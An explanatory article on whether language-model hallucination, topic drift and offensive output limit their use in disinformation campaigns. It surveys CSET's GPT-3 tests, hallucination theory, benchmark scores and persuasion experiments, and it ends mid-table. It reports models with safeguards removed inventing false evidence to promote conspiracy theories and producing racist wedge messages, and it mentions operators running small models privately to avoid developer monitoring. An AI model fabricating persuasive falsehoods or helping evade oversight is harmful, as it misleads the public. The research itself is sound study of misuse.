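# Hallucination, topic drift and harmful outputs in language models: how far they limit disinformation

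## Why were these failures thought to limit disinformation?

A language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of a given text. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced one called GPT-2 but held back the full version over worries about malicious use, according to the defence news site Breaking Defense. Propaganda was an obvious possible misuse, because a program that writes fluent text on any subject could, in principle, do the work of many paid trolls.

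Between 2019 and 2023, language models made up facts, drifted off topic in long texts and sometimes produced abuse that nobody had requested. Researchers, journalists and the developers themselves often cited these failures as a reason to think the models were less of a threat than they appeared. They reasoned that people would still have to write, or at least check, any disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread to deceive.

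### How a language model writes

OpenAI's GPT models often go through two stages of training, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the first, the model learns to predict the next word using a very large collection of internet text. It writes by making this prediction repeatedly. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a high probability to "Paris" and tiny ones to thousands of alternatives, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and then predicts the word after that. In the second stage, people judge the model's outputs, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A chatbot is a model that has had this extra training so that it answers users. GPT-3, the 2020 model behind most of the early evidence, had gone through only the first stage when OpenAI released it.

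No step in generating the text checks whether a sentence is true. The model also chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt (the text a user types in) can produce a good paragraph on one run and a useless one on the next.

### What an influence operation asks of a writer

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. The content can be true, because the deception is often about who is speaking. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which employed hundreds of people and interfered in the 2016 US election, ran accounts that posed as Black Americans and as conservative activists. Some operations try to persuade people, while others try to stir up those who already agree, or to draw attention away from an awkward story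 by filling the conversation with other material.

Whatever its aim, a disinformation operation needs accounts with believable personas, content to publish, and a way to reach people. A language model helps mainly with the writing. Musser (2023) points out in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* that, for some operations, maintaining a network of fake accounts or finding the right channels can cost more than the content does.

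Disinformation can be written as short posts, long articles or conversation, and each is difficult for a different reason. A short post or comment has to sound like an ordinary member of some community for only a sentence or two, but a fake groundswell needs many speakers, and identical wording across accounts reveals the network. A long article has to stay coherent for pages and survive an editor's reading, since operators often hope that a reputable outlet will republish it. The Inside Syria Media Center, a front site run by Russian military intelligence, was exposed when its invented journalists began to plagiarise one another and an editor who had received a submission noticed. In conversation, the writer must respond to whatever the target says and stay in character throughout. Goldstein and colleagues expected one-to-one chat to become a new tactic, though they judged that models in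 2022 had little ability to sustain long dialogue.

### The three failures

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. For example, a model asked for a short history of a real village bakery might write that the shop won a silver medal in Vienna when it never did. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* calls this an open-domain hallucination, a false claim about the world at large. In a closed-domain hallucination, the model adds information that isn't in the text the user provided, such as a medal that appears in its summary of a leaflet about the bakery but not in the leaflet itself.

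*Topic drift* is the gradual departure of a long text or conversation from its subject, its instructions or what it said earlier. A guide to growing tomatoes might turn into a discussion of greenhouse prices, or advise sowing in March on one page and warn against sowing before May on another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, lists the symptoms as repetition, loss of coherence over long passages, self-contradiction and sentences that don't follow from what came before.

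*Harmful output* here means text that is abusive, bigoted, threatening or extreme. For example, a model asked for a cheerful notice about a school bake sale might add that people from the next town are stupid. The term covers such text whether or not the user wanted it, which matters for propaganda because some operators do want it.

### The argument and its weak points

The case for treating these failures as a limit on disinformation runs as follows.

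1. Language models fail unpredictably.
2. A campaign needs text without such failures.
3. Somebody therefore has to check the output, and checking takes skilled labour.
4. So the models are of limited use to a propagandist.

The GPT-3 paper gives an early and unusually clear example of this argument, a social media disinformation bot whose outputs are reliable 99% of the time and incoherent 1% of the time. Such a bot might reduce the number of staff needed, but a person would still have to filter its output, which limits how far the operation can grow. If nobody can predict which posts will be incoherent, someone has to read them all.

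OpenAI's researchers also looked for signs of real use by monitoring forums where people discuss misinformation tactics and fraud. They found a burst of discussion after GPT-2 appeared, but few experiments and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts told them they had seen no change in the operations of well-resourced groups, such as those with state backing, and thought the models might not be worth a large investment. But such groups work in secret, so the lack of visible use is only weak evidence that they weren't using the models. The researchers also acknowledged in the paper that much better reliability could change this assessment for less skilled actors.

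*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarises a workshop held in October 2020. Some participants thought human labour might remain the cheaper way to produce disinformation, while others thought automation would be far cheaper. They agreed that someone should measure the difference. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark study, still identified reliability as the bottleneck, because machine text that needs extensive editing may cost as much, and carry as much risk, as hiring people to write.

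By March 2023 the claim had narrowed. Testers whom OpenAI recruited to probe GPT-4 found that it could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* treated hallucination as a handicap only where reliability is important. A version of the older worry appears in *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of people using a chatbot on disinformation tasks. Participants ran into outdated and incorrect information and trusted the chatbot less as a result. The paper also argues that malicious actors often have to use uncensored models that lag behind the best commercial ones, but this limits them only while the gap stays wide.

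Every claim in the argument can be questioned, including the claim that models fail unpredictably. The failures have never been entirely random. Errors become more likely as a text gets longer, so an operator who writes only short posts avoids many of them. Models also change. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested small models in invented political personas, found that each persona's style stayed very stable across contexts, and concluded that fully automated production of influence content was within reach. Personas with a stable style can still make factual errors, and the paper adds that the same consistency may help investigators detect them.

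Whether a campaign needs clean text depends on its purpose. Badly reasoned arguments are less persuasive, so an operator who wants to change minds has much more reason to care about quality than one who only wants to distract. Errors can also expose a campaign, because investigators often identify fake accounts by small slips such as a misused idiom or a repeated grammatical error. But human writers make those slips, so the relevant standard is the imperfect prose of a low-paid troll on a long shift.

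Checking a model's outputs takes labour, but usually less than writing posts by hand. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that a model saves labour if more than a fifth of its outputs are usable and a person can read at least five posts in the time it takes to write one.

Language models might be of limited use for disinformation even without these failures. If human-written posts are already cheap and most of the expense is accounts and distribution, even a perfect model would save an operator little money. Sceptics often conflated this argument with the one about failures, but the two lead to different predictions, because better models would fix the failures without making accounts or distribution cheaper.

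### CSET's test of GPT-3

*Truth, Lies, and Automation*, published in May 2021 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the best-known early test. OpenAI had given CSET's researchers free access to GPT-3, which was not yet open to the public, and they tried it on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. For much of the work they used what they called a human-machine team, in which a person writes a prompt, the model generates text, and the person selects and edits the text and adjusts the prompt for another try.

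| Task | What the model had to write | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative reiteration | Varied short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human involvement |
| Narrative elaboration | A medium-length story to fit a worldview, starting from something as short as a headline | Good; consistent after fine-tuning (extra training on a small set of examples), which the team did on the older GPT-2 |
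| Narrative manipulation | A news article rewritten with a different slant | Reasonably good with little oversight, in a small study |
| Narrative seeding | New stories that could start a conspiracy theory | Easily matched the style of QAnon; effect on potential followers unknown |
| Narrative wedging | Messages to members of a particular group, meant to prompt action or widen divisions | Credible messages within minutes from a human-machine team; the model used stereotypes and racist language |
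| Narrative persuasion | Messages to change people's views, in some cases tailored to their politics | Human-selected messages shifted survey respondents on two foreign-policy questions |

The seeding task bears most directly on hallucination. QAnon is an American conspiracy theory that grew out of cryptic anonymous posts, and its followers are used to vagueness. Vice quotes the researchers' finding that GPT-3's output suited the genre especially well when the model had trouble staying consistent, and that its provably false statements were "less of an issue" in writing already full of lies. In a demonstration at the Black Hat security conference that summer, the team gave the model five conspiracy tweets about the US election, the names of a few states and some hashtags. Infosecurity Magazine (2021) reported that the resulting posts mentioned Huma Abedin, an aide to Hillary Clinton whom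 none of the inputs had named. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test this material on the public, so the judgment that it matched QAnon's style is their own, and whether believers would have taken it up is unknown.

An invented fact is more of a nuisance in an ordinary news story, but an editor can remove it. The researchers had the model write an article about a protest near the White House in June 2020, and it referred to "Mayor Trump". After they corrected such mistakes and passed the article around the office, most of their colleagues found it hard to say whether a person or a machine had written it. One article shown in one office doesn't prove much, but it does show that checking can take only a few seconds for anyone who follows the news.

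GPT-3 did worse on longer texts. The team took five Associated Press stories from 2020 and early 2021, about events too recent for the model's training data, and had GPT-3 rewrite them with a strong positive or negative slant. Its versions had the intended slant but scored lower for authenticity than real articles. Fine-tuning improved news writing, but the researchers tested this on GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor. Andrew Lohn, one of the team, told an audience that half an hour of training on a fairly small dataset was enough to produce a "New York Times writer". That seems exaggerated, though the table also shows an improvement.

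In the wedging task, harmful output was close to the intended product rather than a defect. Micah Musser, another member of the team, said that a model trained on much of the internet is very effective at insulting particular groups. CSET called the racist language a tendency of particular concern because of the risk to the public. Such language would not hinder an operator who wants two groups to hate each other. Whether it would spoil a message meant to win the target's trust is a separate question.

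The survey had around 1,700 participants, some of whom read GPT-3's arguments about withdrawing US troops from Afghanistan or imposing sanctions on China. In CSET's summary, the share opposed to sanctions doubled after people had seen five short messages. Breaking Defense, reporting on a talk by the team, gave a more modest figure: readers of the arguments against sanctions were 50% more likely to oppose them than a control group. Musser stressed that nobody knew how long the effect would last. People had picked the messages, so the survey measured what GPT-3 could do after a human had thrown out the bad attempts. It can't show what unfiltered output, failures included, would have done. Musser still drew the lesson that a mass of arguments might sway people even if none of them was particularly good.

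CSET concluded overall that the model's drawbacks, including a lack of focus and a tendency to adopt extreme views, matter less in disinformation than in other writing. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes its judgement that no existing autonomous system could replace the whole of the Internet Research Agency, and its description of such systems as "more adept as fabulists than as staid truth-tellers". CSET expected a machine to replace the junior writers, while senior managers gave it instructions and chose the best results. The researchers accepted that somebody has to check the output but denied that this makes the model of little use.

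### A sceptical reply

Press coverage was less careful, and within days The Next Web's *GPT-3’s ability to ‘write disinformation’ is being wildly overstated by the media* (2021) rebutted it. The rebuttal called the model a gibberish generator, as likely to produce nonsense or something racist as a correct answer to a simple question. It argued that GPT-3's articles were useless for deceiving anyone and that its tweets worked only after heavy human curation. It added that troll farms already know which talking points work, and that anyone short of material could use a simple program to collect popular statements from a radical forum. It concluded that a person could make up plausible nonsense faster and more cheaply than GPT-3.

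The Next Web's article overstates part of its case. It offers no measurement for its claim about gibberish, and a model that failed so often could hardly have excelled at short messages with little human help. CSET's own table does not support the view that the longer texts were useless. The remark about curation is fair, at least for the survey. The serious objection is about price, but neither side had evidence on it in 2021. CSET had studied quality, and The Next Web simply asserted that people were cheaper. The article praised the research as strong and criticized the headlines, and it expected that such systems might one day replace human writers in some fields.

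### Reliability as one obstacle among several

Goldstein and colleagues published the fullest treatment of the question from this period in January 2023, after a workshop with 30 experts in October 2021. Their study is not independent of the earlier work, since CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory produced it together and Musser worked on both studies. They divide the vague complaint that models "don't work well enough" into usability, reliability and efficiency, and expect each to improve.

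Usability is how easily a user can get a model to attempt the right task. A model that only continues text may respond to "What is 15 times 37?" with another multiplication question, as if it were writing an exam paper. Users of early models needed practice to phrase requests in ways that avoided this. Developers were already training models to follow instructions, and the paper predicted that if they succeeded, propagandists with little technical skill would be able to use the models.

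Reliability is whether the output is free of obvious errors. The paper restates the old argument more carefully. A propagandist must either trust the model or monitor it constantly. Monitoring costs money, and harder tasks need more skilled monitors, who may be scarce. If the output disappoints too often, the propagandist may not bother with a model at all. The paper lists extreme repetition, loss of coherence over a long output, and invented facts that do not fit the context as failure modes, but not offensive text.

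They attributed part of the problem to the training cutoff. A model trained before the pandemic will invent plausible answers if asked about COVID-19. This is a handicap for an operator who wants to shape how people see breaking news, but the authors expected developers to reduce it by retraining models on fresh data or connecting them to regularly updated external databases.

More efficient training makes models cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars in 2020, and by 2022 the company MosaicML put the cost of training a model of similar quality at under $500,000. Although cheaper models don't make fewer mistakes, they let more people try to produce disinformation and make it easier to discard bad output.

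Goldstein and colleagues note that not every task needs the same reliability. Bots that sometimes post incoherent tweets might suit a propagandist who wants to cause chaos around a topic. Musser later went further, suggesting that operators could already run existing models with no human review in campaigns of distraction. Goldstein and colleagues add a condition in a footnote, that the errors must not make the accounts easier to detect or trace back to their operators. A nonsensical post does no harm to a chaos campaign if readers scroll past it, but the operator could lose the whole network if it leads an investigator to the other accounts.

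## Why do models make up facts, and how often do they do it now?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why language models make up facts. In the first stage of training, models learn to predict text, which leads to false statements even if all the training text is true. The second stage could remove most of these false statements, but developers usually grade models in a way that rewards guessing. The paper was written by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

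In one of their examples, from May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), when Adam Kalai was born, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none of them in the autumn, when Kalai's birthday falls. Birthdays make a good test case because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell most words correctly by processing enough English, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's.

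### Why predicting text leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues begin with a task easier than writing, which they call Is-It-Valid. A program receives a list of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible errors picked at random. It has to label each one valid or not.

Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every possible statement. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible false statements. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 1,000, and invalid otherwise. The paper then proves that a model which labels badly must also write badly:

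$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, and err_iiv is the share of the list that it labels wrongly. The numbers of valid and false statements are |V| and |E|. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cutoff and their total probability in its training text.

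The factor of 2 arises because false statements fill half the list, so each of the 1,000 false statements accounts for 1/2,000 of the test. The model wrongly accepts one only if its probability of writing that statement is above 1/1,000. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the labelling error rate.

The model can also reject true statements because it gave them too little probability. If its probabilities are right overall, it still has to produce low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training text. Nearly all the low-probability statements it could produce are false, so most of those it does produce will be false too, and the factor of two holds again.

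The two subtracted terms are usually small. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, which subtracts about half a percentage point. The first stage of training also keeps δ small, because a model that gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cutoff could improve its predictions with a simple rescaling. When nothing in the training text separates true statements from false ones, labelling is little better than guessing, so about half the labels are wrong and the formula puts the rate of writing errors close to 100%.

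### Facts that appear only once

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the paper argues that a model's error rate after the first stage of training should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from it. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next item would be new.

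Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern someone new. The model can only guess at those, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so its error rate is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%. The exact theorem subtracts corrections for chance, which come to about two percentage points with 100 million statements, so the guaranteed minimum is nearer 18%. The paper describes a procedure that does hardly any worse than 20%, so this minimum is close to the best that a model with well-matched probabilities can do.

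Models rarely get country capitals wrong because the training text repeats them many times. Almost none appear only once, so the minimum error rate is near zero. This suggests that a propagandist writing about a president would run into fewer errors of this kind than one writing about a town councillor whose name appeared only once in the training text.

Some errors have causes other than rare facts. GPT-3's "Mayor Trump" error can't have come from a shortage of text about Donald Trump. Kalai and colleagues attribute some errors to models that represent a problem badly. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably in part because models process text in chunks of several letters, while a related model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly. Invented book and article references may also be errors of this kind, since most publications are mentioned in many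 places. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training text.

The floor applies only to models with no training beyond the first stage, such as GPT-3 when CSET tested it. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly. Further training can move a chatbot closer to this behavior.

### Why guessing pays

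Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 of them, and each has a one-in-four chance of guessing right on each of the other 40. If one model always guesses on those 40 and the other answers "I don't know", the first will score 70 on average and the second will score 60.

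| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Ordinary score | Score if each error costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Model that abstains | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The guesser scores higher under ordinary scoring, despite giving 30 false answers. If each error subtracts a point, the abstainer scores higher, because a one-in-four guess then loses half a point on average. To reward answers only when the chance of being right is above some threshold *t*, a test should set the penalty for an error at *t*/(1 − *t*) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

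Kalai and colleagues found that, of ten influential benchmarks, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave a little. Developers use such scores to decide which models to release and which training methods to keep, so they may unintentionally select for guessing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* version, adds some evidence from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

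The researchers also tried a simple way to reduce hallucination on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and gave its answer only if the two versions agreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who adopted it would rank lower on an ordinary accuracy leaderboard. But when a point was deducted for each error, GPT-5's average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The researchers therefore want test-setters to keep the existing benchmarks but state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question.

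The argument about incentives is weaker for open questions than for multiple-choice ones. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a random guess on a multiple-choice question always has a real chance of being right, so guessing raises the expected score even for a model with no relevant knowledge. On an open question, guessing helps only if the model has some information to go on. A blind guess at an obscure name is almost never right, so the incentive can't be the whole reason models make such guesses.

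### Can a model learn to say that it doesn't know?

Telling a model the penalty for an error has had mixed results. In the *Nature* study, all four models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of three or nine points, all four would have scored higher by answering nothing.

Smaller models hardly respond to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. With a stated threshold of 75%, they declined to answer 20% of questions on average. A line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should have increased it. Offering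 the phrase therefore affected abstention far more than changing the threshold did. Moon found a related pattern in *I-CALM* (2026), which rewards abstention through the prompt without changing the model. The reward for abstaining had much more effect than the penalty for errors.

A high abstention rate can therefore be misleading, because a model that declines nine in ten questions makes few false statements but is of little use to anyone, including people spreading disinformation.

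Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten open-weight models to see how they end up answering questions that have no available answer. Just before writing its first word, a model scores every word it could use. The researchers compared the highest-scoring word that would begin an answer with the highest-scoring word that would begin an admission of ignorance. The difference between the two scores predicted what the model did next about 98% of the time. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

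They then worked out which parts of each model produced the difference. Typically, about 5% of the components accounted for most of it. The components that favoured answering tended to act in the earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the result. The model contained information that the question was unanswerable, but this information had too little influence on the output.

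Strengthening the late components cut wrongly answered questions from 30% to 20%, but the models also declined 42% of the questions they should have answered, up from 32%. A small separate program that read the same components did better, making the right decision 12 percentage points more often and cutting unnecessary abstentions to 13%. These results concern only unanswerable questions, so they don't show what happens when a model gives the wrong date for a birthday that is on record.

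Some researchers think that hallucination can't be eliminated. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) offer a proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer the model with the same number gives. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the Kalai paper, argues instead that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain.

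The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mohsin and colleagues count any reply that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". They prove that no model can answer every question correctly, but the proof allows for one that very rarely says anything false. It also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong on the questions people actually ask.

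### How AA-Omniscience measures errors

The most useful current figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. The models have no access to the web or to any documents, and are told to answer only if they are confident. A separate model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

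The benchmark reports three main figures:

- **Accuracy** is correct answers divided by all questions.
- **Hallucination rate** is incorrect answers divided by all questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined.
- **Net score** is correct answers minus incorrect ones, divided by all questions and multiplied by 100. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstains every time scores 0.

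The hallucination rate is easy to misread, because it leaves out every question that the model answered correctly. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, set a record for accuracy of 67.2% in September 2026, while its hallucination rate was 72.6%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model tested in 2025, had an accuracy of only 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. Converted to 1,000 questions, the results look like this:

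| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 160 | 672 |
| Incorrect | 218 | 238 |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 622 | 90 |
| Hallucination rate | 218 of 840, or 26% | 238 of 328, or 73% |
| Net score | −6 | 43 |

The two models gave nearly the same number of wrong answers. Fable 5.1 has a far higher hallucination rate mainly because there were far fewer questions it didn't answer correctly, and it guessed at most of those.

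Of the answers the models gave, about a quarter of Fable 5.1's and about half of Haiku's were wrong. This share would matter more than the other three figures to anyone who publishes a model's answers unchecked. It would still overstate the errors in ordinary writing, because Artificial Analysis chose questions that only an expert should be able to answer and removed those that models found too easy. A post about a well-known politician seldom depends on such facts. These error rates also don't measure whether mistakes make propaganda less persuasive.

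### The latest figures

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. The best net score has risen quickly since then.

| Date | Version | Model with the best net score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Original | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| April 2026 | Original | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 33 |
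| June 2026 | Original | Claude Fable 5 | 40 |
| Autumn 2026 | Original | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| Early December 2026 | v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 |

The April figure is from *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, the June one from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the autumn one from its *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it, so easier questions can't explain the jump to 67.

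Fable 5.2, the most accurate model available, answers 79% of questions correctly on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Its net score is 67, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it failed to get right, or about 57%, which means it still guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer.

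Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, by contrast, share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so they gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions. They also answered fewer correctly. Their net scores are no higher than the third-placed entry's 64, so their accuracy can't be much above 65%. Developers can now choose between a model that answers more questions and one that makes fewer false statements, and leading companies have made different choices.

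LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, is next at 8%. On the original version, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining most questions, so a low rate is not evidence of wide knowledge. Artificial Analysis has found that accuracy among open-weight models generally rises with size. A small model that an operator runs privately to avoid a developer's monitoring will therefore probably have fewer facts to draw on.

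Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which should be read with caution. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first announced a rate of 4.2%. Within hours it changed this to 2% and lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. A 2% rate on a company's own test isn't comparable to a 57% rate on AA-Omniscience, where the questions are unusually hard and the total excludes correct answers.

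### What search and supplied documents change

All the AA-Omniscience figures are for models working from memory. Many chatbots can now search the web. The software finds relevant pages and adds passages from them to the prompt before the model writes its answer. A user can get the same effect by pasting in a document.

Web search largely removes the problem of rare facts, because a fact no longer has to appear in the training text many times, or at all. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none of them searched the web. They gave three different titles, with dates from 2002 to 2007 and, in two cases, the wrong university. The dissertation dates from 2001 and is listed under its real title, so a successful search would probably have given them the right answer.

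Propagandists often don't need the model's memory either. They can give it the news story they want rewritten with a slant, as CSET did with Associated Press articles, or the talking points they want repeated. The remaining risk is that the model adds something the source doesn't contain.

That risk is still considerable when the source lacks the information requested. Two of the three question sets that Nguyen and colleagues used supply a text from which the answer is missing. One is a reading-comprehension test with misleading passages, and the other removes one of the documents needed to work out the answer. Averaged over all three sets, the models were inclined to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the figure is a poor guide to the best chatbots, but it is relevant to operators who run open-weight models on their own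 machines.

Search can also fail because a model needs some knowledge to search well. For example, Jackson and colleagues note that a model has to interpret an acronym correctly before it can look for the right thing. Mohsin and colleagues argue that adding more retrieved text eventually makes answers worse, because irrelevant passages take up limited space that useful ones need. And if a search finds nothing, a model trained on ordinary benchmarks still has the same incentive to guess.

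Events after training remain a special case, as they were when Goldstein and colleagues wrote about COVID-19. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Without search, it may have no information about later changes. If a minister resigned in July, the training text would still name that minister in thousands of places. Such repetition normally protects a model from error, but here it makes the outdated answer more likely.

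Benchmark scores are a poor measure of this problem. Fewer than 2% of the original questions in AA-Omniscience, released in 2025, concerned information that first became public that year, so the scores mostly reflect settled knowledge. For this week's news, a model depends entirely on what the operator supplies or a search returns. In the first hours after an event, that may be only a few pages, some of them wrong and some perhaps planted.

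## Does a made-up fact make propaganda less effective?

A made-up fact usually does little to weaken propaganda unless somebody checks it and tells the audience it is false. In persuasion experiments, people rarely noticed when a chatbot's claims were false, and false claims were associated with about as much change of opinion as true ones. But the researchers paid the participants, and nobody contradicted the chatbot while it argued. Real campaigns have to win people's attention and face opponents who can contradict them.

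How much a made-up fact weakens propaganda also depends on the kind of falsehood. Suppose an operator wants to turn a town against its new water plant and uses a language model to write the posts. An *intended falsehood* is one the operator asked for, such as the claim that the plant is poisoning children. A *helpful error* is one the model adds without the operator noticing, and which happens to support the message. The model might write that a similar plant in Norway closed after 40 people fell ill, when no such plant existed. A *damaging error* contradicts the message or is easy to expose. The post might give the name of a mayor who left office two years ago as the current one, get the plant's opening date wrong or cite a report from a university that doesn't exist.

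The same made-up fact can help propaganda with one reader and hurt it with another. The claim about the Norwegian plant may frighten a parent scrolling on a phone, but it becomes a liability once a local reporter calls Norway to check it.

### Falsehoods that the operator wants

A model's tendency to invent evidence helps people who spread falsehoods deliberately, provided that readers believe the evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this on nearly 4,000 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a chatbot that argued either for or against it.

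In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. When the chatbot argued for a theory, belief in it rose by 13.6 points on average, and when it argued against one, belief fell by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be due to chance. About a quarter of the chatbot's claims for the theories were clearly false, but participants still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them.

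The standard GPT-4o had similar effects. When the researchers told it to use only accurate claims, the share of false claims fell from 23% to 6%, and the average rise in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model refused to argue for the theory, or started with accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. But even when the model argued for the theory, the effect was only 64% as large as without the instruction. Made-up facts therefore seem to help persuade people when the message itself is false, probably because good evidence for a false theory is scarce.

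Propaganda doesn't need made-up facts to work, though. In both experiments that lacked the accuracy instruction, belief rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The chatbot misled people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context. Fact-checkers can't flag a claim that is technically true, so a careful operator might prefer this method.

A later experiment used four models that were among the most advanced at the time, and gave them permission to invent evidence.

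| Model told to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | −14.0 |

Of the three models that usually cooperated, the one that made up the least information raised belief in the theory the most. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that accuracy is more persuasive, but it doesn't suggest that extra falsehoods help either. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, and this, rather than hallucination, would have stopped an operator who relied on it.

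In the same experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would publish a post supporting the theory rose by less than nine percentage points with both Claude and Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about sharing something that may be false, because it could harm their reputation. An operator who depends on followers to spread a story would therefore gain less than the rise in belief implies.

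### Errors that happen to suit the message

The largest study of what makes chatbots persuasive is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part in experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, had a conversation of two to ten turns, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

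The researchers used one model to pick out 466,769 checkable claims and another, with web search, to rate their accuracy. On a sample of 198 messages, the ratings correlated closely (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. The researchers then searched for the combination of model, training and instructions that shifted opinion most.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
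| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation (approximate) | 0.9 | 6.6 |

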